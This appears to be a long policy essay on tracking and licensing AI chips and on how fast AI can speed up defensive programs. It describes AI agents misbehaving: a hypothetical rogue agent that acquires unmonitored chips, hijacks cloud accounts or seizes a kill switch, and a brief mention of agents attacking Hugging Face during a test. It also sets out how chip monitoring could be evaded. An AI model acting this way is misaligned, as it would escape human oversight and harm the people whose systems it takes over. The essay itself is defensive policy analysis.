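In 2025, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who once designed chips as a physicist, was planning a bill to make regulators write rules for tracking chips and for stopping unlicensed ones from starting up. He now plans to introduce a bill next year that would require a license to operate an advanced chip. The system would check the license before the chip could connect.

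The methods are at very different stages:

| Method | What it provides | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and shipping records | Where chips should be | In use, but easy to forge |
| Cloud customer checks | Who is using the chips | In use |
| Audits of cloud computing | How much each customer uses | Possible within about a year |
| Delay-based location checks | Roughly where a chip is | In early use |
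| On-site inspection | Which chips are present and working | In use, but needs many staff |
| Monitors on a cluster's cables | Whether it runs what the owner declares | Design only |
| Metering built into the chip | How much a chip does, and perhaps what | No working prototype |
| License needed to start a chip | A way to stop it | Planned bill |

Avellar and Grunewald expect that regulators could put the first five methods in the table into practice within about a year. The US export agency has limited money and outdated technology, so they would have private companies and accredited auditors do much of the work. The system for accrediting those auditors does not exist yet.

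### US legislation and the first large pilot

The main proposal in Congress is the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. In July, it was due to go into the Senate's annual defense bill with two other proposals to limit China's access to AI chips, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Negotiators were still working on the defense bill in mid-November and expected to release the final text in December.

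Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes the version that the House committee passed. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the mechanism. "Periodic" audits would be enough, but an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them, as the Super Micro case suggests.

The Senate version would require location checks sooner, but stronger features such as workload verification could take three years from the day the bill becomes law. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarizes the timetable as 180 days for location checks, a year to study the stronger features, and up to two more years before chips would have to include them.

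The Semiconductor Industry Association, a chip makers' group that includes Nvidia, objected in March that the tracking rules were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Foster says Nvidia's own representatives told him, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed Foster's account.

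Nvidia's behavior since then supports Foster. Its Fleet Intelligence service has been free to customers since May and works on its Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). It uses server data and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a large pilot, but it probably covers less than 1 percent of the world's AI compute.

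On November 30, Nvidia made the service compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The US government had just tightened its own rules. The Commerce Department released an interim rule on November 16 (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*), and a rule on remote access to chips took effect three days later (AiSeek, 2026, *NVIDIA to introduce Fleet Intelligence in 2025 to verify the location*). As recently as July, US export rules had not directly covered cloud access.

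Whistleblowers may also help expose smuggling. In May, the Senate unanimously passed a separate bill to reward them, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. A rogue agent that hires people to buy chips would run a similar risk of exposure.

### How quickly new chips replace old ones

Suppose that from today every new chip has a monitoring feature, no older chip can get one, and nobody retires any chips. If total compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the unmonitored share after *t* years is:

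1 / *g*^*t*

If the total doubles every year, it is eight times as large after three years, and unmonitored chips are one eighth of it. Real growth has been faster:

| Yearly growth | What it measures | Unmonitored share after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Round number for illustration | 12.5% |
| 2.6-fold | Computing capacity, latest estimate | 5.7% |
| 3-fold | Installed compute in 2025 | 3.7% |
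| 4.6-fold | Capacity to run AI agents, latest estimate | 1.0% |

The three measured rates come from Epoch AI. The last is higher because newer chips are especially good at running agents. Epoch AI also estimates that new capacity doubles every nine months, but that covers only the chips sold in each quarter, not all the chips in use.

At the latest rate of 2.6, the unmonitored share would fall below 10 percent in about two and a half years and below 1 percent in almost five. That is impressive coverage by the standards of software patching, but all the unmonitored chips would still exist. A rogue agent needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the world's total they make up.

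Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI compute in January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100 chips. If it has grown at the 2.6-fold annual rate since then, it is now equivalent to about 36 million. If the monitoring requirement starts in a year, the unmonitored stock will be about 94 million. Each year of delay multiplies the number of unmonitored chips by 2.6, though their share of the total still falls on the same schedule once the requirement begins.

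An agent would need only a tiny fraction of the unmonitored chips. One in a thousand would give it 94,000. If each chip is treated as an H100 and each installation of a model like Kimi K3 uses 64, that is enough for about 1,470 installations, each of which could run many copies at once.

Old chips will not break quickly enough to solve this. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of failures. At that rate, almost 99 percent would still work after three years. Owners also retire working chips when newer ones are cheaper to run, but they may sell the old ones to someone who is harder to find.

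The example is too pessimistic about location checks. A software update can add them to some existing chips, and Fleet Intelligence already works on chip models from several years ago. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that many other deployed chips lack the necessary firmware, and will lack it for as long as they are in use. Someone could also combine old, unregistered chips with new ones to train a larger AI model than the regulator expects. The example best fits features that need new hardware, such as tamper-proof metering.

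### Fewer chips for the same ability

AI developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training time stayed the same, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 after about four years at the slowest rate, or a little over a year at the fastest. A rule that covers only clusters of more than 10,000 chips would not cover that training run.

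Epoch AI has found that the cost of running models at a fixed level of performance also falls, by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Some of that comes from cheaper chips, so the number of operations needed falls by less. Even if it fell only 3-fold a year, the old unmonitored chips could run 27 times as many agents of a given ability after three years.

Barnett proposes restricting training early, before anyone creates a model that would be dangerous on a few chips. Governments would also have to lower the size limit over time and restrict some AI research, which would be much harder to enforce than a rule about data centers. For a model whose weights are already public, chip monitoring can only slow the spread, but that can still help because by then defenders would have far more compute than a rogue agent on leftover chips.

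### Hacked servers and trusted owners

A hacked server is a different problem because every record lists a legitimate user. An agent that steals a hospital's cloud account has in effect already passed the identity check. A commentary in Tech Policy Press makes a similar point about smuggling, noting that a chip in Singapore would have the same location whether it served an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

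Cloud companies can look for sudden changes in how a customer uses its chips, and the customer may notice a higher bill. These checks should catch an agent that takes a lot of chip time fairly quickly. An agent that takes a few spare hours from each of thousands of accounts would be harder to find, though it would also have trouble running a large model that way.

Monitoring chips would have helped even less against the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A device on the cluster's cables would only have shown that OpenAI was running its own model in its own test. Someone would still have had to look at what the agents were doing. But if staff decide to shut down a large number of agents, a good record of which chips are running them would make it easier to check that none are left.

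### Tampering and refusal

Avellar and Grunewald accept that any single feature can be defeated, but argue that a method is still worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive. A smuggler who has to fake a location signal, build dummy servers and forge shipping papers has three chances to make a mistake. This is a good argument about smuggling, where regulators gain something from every shipment they stop, but it is weaker if one undetected cluster is enough to cause a catastrophe.

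Inspectors also have to look for undeclared sites. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency focused on declared nuclear facilities in Iraq and missed a secret weapons program. Chip inspectors could make the same mistake if they only checked serial numbers at registered data centers.

Whole countries may refuse to take part. China holds about a tenth of the world's AI compute and makes some of its own chips, and American law can't require trackers in those. Tom's Hardware notes that China became wary of Nvidia's chips when it suspected they could be tracked. Armies everywhere will be reluctant to let foreigners into their data centers, and some governments may stockpile chips in case of a ban.

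Barnett thinks that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might deal with a few governments that refuse, as long as they do not have too many chips. If rivals do not trust the monitoring equipment, they could switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it. This would be very expensive, because nobody could use the chips in the meantime. Rival governments share an interest in stopping an agent that none of them controls, so they may agree to do that before they agree to limit their own AI programs.

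### Privacy and power

Monitoring everything AI chips do would expose companies' trade secrets and people's private conversations with AI models. Hashes reduce the exposure because an inspector can compare them without reading the data. Drexler's structured transparency would let inspectors ask further questions only about specific suspicions. But inspectors will sometimes have to look inside a declared program to check whether it is harmless.

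A remote off switch for chips would be more dangerous than tracking their location. Whoever controlled it could shut down a rival's hospitals or a critic's newspaper as well as a rogue agent. A rogue agent that gained control of the switch could disable the computers defenders were using against it. Nvidia opposes kill switches, and Congress has so far chosen to locate chips without being able to shut them off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill of that name, quotes a clause saying the bill should not be read as requiring a kill switch.

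Foster's license plan would go further. Legislators could limit the danger by applying the plan only to large clusters, or by requiring several institutions to agree before anyone revokes a license. They would also have to decide whether chips keep running when the licensing system fails. Letting them run gives an agent a reason to attack the system, but stopping them means a single outage could shut down much of the world's AI, including the services that defenders depend on.

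These fears could also reduce coverage. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in US technology. Buyers who distrust American chips may turn to Chinese ones. For now, they would give up a lot of performance. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger has only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. If that gap narrows, foreign buyers will have more power to reject monitoring they consider intrusive.

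## What AI can speed up in a defensive buildout, and what it cannot

Monitoring AI chips requires software that engineers can write in months, but also laws and hardware that take years. The other defenses also combine fast and slow work, so the table compares them stage by stage. "Measured" means someone recorded the time or the count, "planned" means the figure is an official deadline, and "inferred" means it is an estimate based on smaller programs or simple models.

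| Stage | Time or pace | Basis | Has AI shortened it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software: finding flaws | 37,966 candidates in a year | Measured | Yes, greatly | Anthropic's dashboard |
| Software: checking them | 6,376 in the same year | Measured | Not enough to keep up | Anthropic's dashboard |
| Software: patching open-source code | 629 of 5,087 reported flaws so far | Measured | Little so far | Maintainers are overloaded |
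| Software: installing patches | 13% of Log4j downloads still vulnerable after almost three years | Measured | No sign of it | Sonatype's download counts |
| Software: proving code safe | 20 person-years for seL4 | Measured | Yes, greatly | Claude's proofs of simpler properties for 123 libraries |
| Encryption: choosing standards | 8 years | Measured | No | NIST's dates |
| Encryption: new key agreement on the web | 3 years to reach half of visits | Measured | No sign of it | Cloudflare's traffic |
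| Encryption: replacing the rest in US agencies | 11 years from the first standards | Planned | Not yet | The 2035 deadline |
| Disease: from sample to warning | 7 days | Measured | Partly | AI cut reviewers' work by about 80% |
| Disease: national sewage testing | 3 years to cover 45% of Americans | Measured | No sign of it | CDC's targeted system |
| Disease: untargeted testing in most countries | 5–10 years or more | Inferred | Unknown | Smaller programs |
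| Chips: location checks by software | About 6 months to cover 100,000 chips | Measured | No sign of it | Nvidia's tracking service |
| Chips: new security hardware in 90% of computing capacity | About 5½ years | Inferred | Unknown | 3 years for the rule, then 2½ for new chips to outnumber old ones |

AI has helped most with finding flaws in code and proving that code has none. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 percent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026.

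The figures in the other rows show how long the work takes without capable AI. NIST ran most of its search for new algorithms, and most companies dealt with Log4Shell, before AI models could have helped much, so these figures don't show that people tried to speed up those stages with AI and failed.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same arithmetic applies to any project. If a project takes *T* years and AI makes a share *f* of the work run *s* times faster, the new total is:

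*T* × (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a defensive program takes five years and AI makes 60 percent of it run ten times faster. That portion shrinks from three years to 0.3, but the rest still takes two years, so the whole program takes 2.3 years. Even if AI could finish its portion instantly, the program would take two years.

Once the AI is ten times faster, further speedups can save less than four months, while halving the slow part would save a year. A government in this position should therefore spend its next dollar on installers or faster permits instead of a better model.

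AI could have sped up only a small part of the response to Log4Shell. Apache released a patch 16 days after an engineer reported the flaw, but almost three years later about 13 percent of Log4j downloads were still vulnerable. An instant patch would have shortened that period by about 1.5 percent.

But AI might have helped far more by finding the flaw earlier. It had been in the code for more than eight years. If a model had caught it before developers built the code into thousands of products, hardly anyone would have had to install a patch. Amdahl's law leaves out this benefit because it assumes a fixed amount of work in the slow stages.

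The amount of work can also grow. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidate flaws between early September and early November, while its public ledger recorded only 15 more fixes. The number of fixes is probably too low, because the ledger lags behind Anthropic's own count of patches. Over the same period, the number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to about 1,670. Some of that increase may be due to the timing of Anthropic's updates, but it is also consistent with VulnCheck's warning that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find the flaw first.

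The formula also assumes that the slow work and the fast work happen one after the other. If they can run side by side, overlapping them alone cuts the five-year program to three years, and adding AI cuts it to two.

### Five kinds of delay

AI speeds up thinking and coding the most, especially inside companies that control their own software. Anthropic reported in May that several Glasswing partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, and that one release from Palo Alto Networks had over five times the usual number of patches. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300 serious vulnerabilities that notable organizations disclosed in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

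**Testing in the real world** takes longer because researchers have to wait for people, animals and machines to respond. Moderna settled on the genetic sequence for its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public, and almost all of the time from then until approval went to trials, production and review. Some of that time was unavoidable. However well a vaccine is designed, researchers have to vaccinate about 30,000 people and then wait to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that strikes 1 person in 10,000.

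**Manufacturing and installation** depend on factories and workers. AI can design a better air filter or find the best sites for one, but people still have to make and install it. The need to make and install new hardware is also the main obstacle to securing old routers and factory controllers that cannot take new encryption.

**Law and procurement** are slow partly by design. A model can draft a chip-tracking bill in minutes, but legislators still need time to hear from the companies and citizens it would affect. An agency then has to write the rules, find the money and choose a supplier. Although some of this delay is needless, the process also helps a democracy catch mistakes.

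**Consent between states** is the least predictable. AI might help governments find a deal or check that others are keeping it, but a government can understand a proposal and still refuse it. For example, countries that expect flight bans after reporting an outbreak have a reason not to report it, and better analysis of the virus doesn't remove that reason.

A long schedule can also contain slack. Cloudflare's seems to have, since the company moved its encryption deadline two years earlier the day after the NSA's warning.

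### How far the slow parts will give way

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, asks how much progress would speed up with AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs as millions of copies. He borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a project that is short of something else may gain little from more intelligence. He lists five things that can hold it back:

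- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** No amount of reasoning can detect a new virus in a city where nobody takes samples.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- **Human constraints.** These include laws, habits and the behavior of governments.
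- **Physical laws.** The speed of light is one, and it happens to help defenders, because location checks on chips rely on it.

Even so, Amodei guesses that such AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, though he is very skeptical that it could fit 100 years of progress into one. Many experiments can run in parallel, but each line of research needs some minimum number of attempts. He also expects AI to find ways around these limits over time, for instance with laboratory models that make some animal experiments unnecessary.

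Clinical trials are his best example of a limit that can be loosened. He argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. As a rule of thumb, doubling the size of the effect cuts the number of patients needed to about a quarter. He thinks regulators could arguably have approved the COVID-19 vaccines in about two months instead of nine. A larger effect makes it easier to show that a vaccine prevents disease, but it doesn't make rare side effects easier to find.

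Anthropic's experience since then supports the first half of his account. Human review now limits its work on software flaws, and its dashboard shows many confirmed bugs that nobody has had time to report.

Anthropic's attempt to get around that limit has been less convincing so far. In October, it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans the code of open-source projects that sign up and sends them the results without human review. VulnCheck looked at 34 published reports for curl, the data-transfer tool. The maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine. For this project, at least, the service mostly moved the checking from Anthropic to the maintainers. Curl is well tested and may not be typical, and the scanner could improve.

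Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organizations will set the pace of change. They criticize AI executives who predict a century of progress in a few years, linking to Amodei's essay as the example, and say this view often ignores organizational and legal obstacles. That is a little unfair to Amodei, whose essay lists such obstacles. They disagree with him mainly about how soon those obstacles will be overcome.

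They also criticize people who identify an obstacle, such as slow clinical trials, without asking whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and how regulators would have to change. A defensive program could take the same approach, for example by fixing the process when a health department takes four days to upload results by hand.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention. The past month offers some evidence against such long delays. Nvidia made its tracking service compulsory for a class of foreign customers, and Cloudflare brought its deadline forward. In both cases, one company could make the decision and carry out most of it itself. Where thousands of hospitals, maintainers or health departments each have to act, the record so far fits the paper's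 argument better.

They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones, which helps explain the table. Running an exploit shows whether it works, and a proof checker shows whether a proof is valid, but no comparable test shows whether a hospital can safely shut down its records system tonight.

### Speeding up the protective tools

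Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that people can choose which AI applications arrive first. Companies will eventually build most of the valuable ones, but markets have gaps, and a determined group could bring some protective tools forward by months or even years. The group could do this on its own, whereas delaying a dangerous tool often requires wide agreement.

Small gains in speed could matter because they can make a defense available before the attack it is meant to counter. Suppose a model that can design a new kind of attack is due in twelve months, and a tool that can detect the attack is due in fourteen. Finishing the tool three months sooner would make it available one month before the model.

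Forethought suggests several ways to do this:

1. Collect the specialized data that a model will need.
2. Write tests that show developers whether the tool is improving.
3. Build the surrounding software that helps a general model do the job.
4. Persuade AI companies and governments to reserve computing power for it.
5. Remove obstacles outside AI, such as an awkward interface or an institution that isn't ready to adopt the tool.

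The October proofs illustrate how much preparation can help. Without the libraries' existing fuzz tests, someone would first have had to specify what each library must never do.

Good tests can also help attackers. CyberGym, for example, measures the ability to find vulnerabilities, so training a model to do well on it also makes the model more useful to attackers. It would be safer to invest in tests of writing safe patches or spotting intruders.

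Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* adds that planning for the near future is easier because methods may change. It therefore favors short-term gains, or work that should remain useful, such as high-quality datasets, over software built around one model.

The weakness of the argument is that a finished tool doesn't protect anyone until it is installed. If installation takes two years, the detector in the example starts working in month 35 instead of month 38, which is still long after the attack becomes possible. Step 5 is therefore probably the most valuable for the defenses in the table, although it involves the least AI.

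### Ways around the slow stages

**Automatic updates** remove the wait for each owner to act. They can work very well, as they do for browsers, but a bad update spreads just as quickly as a good one. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. If the company had sent it to 1 percent of them first and waited a few hours, about 85,000 would have crashed. Automatic updates don't help devices whose makers have stopped supporting them, and they make the update system a target for attackers.

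**Emergency powers** can let governments settle legal arguments before a crisis, but they can't supply equipment that doesn't exist. A law might let a regulator order cloud companies to suspend suspicious accounts for three days if two agencies agree and a judge reviews the order afterward. The US Food and Drug Administration already has a similar emergency power, which it used in 2020 to authorize COVID-19 vaccines before full approval. Such powers need narrow triggers and a fixed time limit because governments can abuse them. A rogue agent could also fake an emergency to make defenders shut down their own systems.

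**Stockpiles** solve that problem for things whose design is known in advance, such as respirators, spare network equipment and chemicals for diagnostic tests. Governments can't stockpile a vaccine against an unknown virus, though they can store the raw materials. Stockpiles also need upkeep. The United States handed out many of its respirators during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not fully replaced them by 2020. NIST has done something similar to stockpiling for encryption by approving backup algorithms in case the main ones fail.

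**Robots** could eventually do much of the physical work. The powerful AI that Amodei describes could control existing robots and laboratory equipment, so it might run a sequencing laboratory overnight. Replacing old devices or fitting air filters would require owners' permission to enter their buildings and far more robots than exist, which factories would have to build. A fleet of 10,000 that doubled every year would take almost seven years to reach a million. For the next few years, robots therefore seem more useful in laboratories than for work in every building.

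**Building before the capability arrives** looks like the most powerful of these options. If the two slow years of the five-year program go to permits, contracts and equipment that don't depend on the new AI system, a government could finish that part beforehand. Only the three years of work that AI can speed up would remain when the system arrives. At ten times the speed, that work would take less than four months, compared with 2.3 years for the whole program.

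Builders who start early have to guess what they will need. Cryptographers started replacing encryption early, and Anthropic's attack on lattices has raised some doubt about the main replacement they chose. Early builders should therefore favor measures that help against many threats, such as accurate lists of equipment, tested backups and contracts that let them change the product later.

### Whether attackers gain more

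Attackers can use the same AI as defenders, and they don't need a regulator's approval or a hospital's permission. AI may therefore speed up a larger share of their work than of the defenders' work.

The clearest evidence concerns attackers who work backward from a patch to the flaw it fixes. This used to take scarce experts a long time, which protected defenders who were slow to patch. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on known flaws in Firefox and Windows and found that the work now takes hours, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits*. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's public models also produced working exploits with their safeguards off, though they did worse than Mythos.

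Amdahl's law implies that AI can put defenders behind if it speeds up a larger share of the attackers' work than of theirs. Suppose that, once a patch is out, attackers need 20 days to work out the flaw and 5 to find targets and deliver the attack, while a hospital needs 25 days to test and install the patch, so both finish at the same time. If AI makes the first part of the attack ten times faster, the attackers need only 7 days and the hospital is exposed for 18. A hospital that could install the patch in 5 days would still finish before them.

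Attackers also have slow stages. Xiao and colleagues note that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection all take time and resources. Someone making a pathogen has to wait for living cells to grow, just as a vaccine company does. Skipping tests makes an attack more likely to fail, and a failed attempt can warn the victim. That risk may not deter an agent that can try thousands of targets, but it probably matters to one that depends on a single attack.

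Defenders can also avoid the race by finding a flaw before they release the software, because attackers then have no patch to study and users have no update to install. AI helps developers most here, since they see the code first and can change it immediately.

Attackers do not yet appear to be exploiting many of the flaws Anthropic has found. By November, VulnCheck had tracked 442 published vulnerabilities whose discovery could be attributed to the company, and knew of attacks on only two. This provides little evidence about flaws that attackers find themselves, and downloadable models have only recently become good at hacking.

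Anthropic is nevertheless shortening its disclosure deadlines because it expects defenders to have less time. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that, for flaws Anthropic reports from January 1, 2027, it will wait 30 days instead of 90 before publishing serious ones, and 45 days for the rest. Anthropic says the old limit assumed that people wrote the fixes and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon, but it now sees others independently finding the same flaws more often.

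The shorter limit may push maintainers to act faster, and Anthropic promises to include a patch or workaround with its reports where possible. But some serious flaws have already passed the old 90-day limit without publication. If maintainers can't keep up, the new rule will expose unfixed flaws to attackers. Anthropic will negotiate longer deadlines for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update. That is sensible, but the extra time helps only until another model finds the same flaw.
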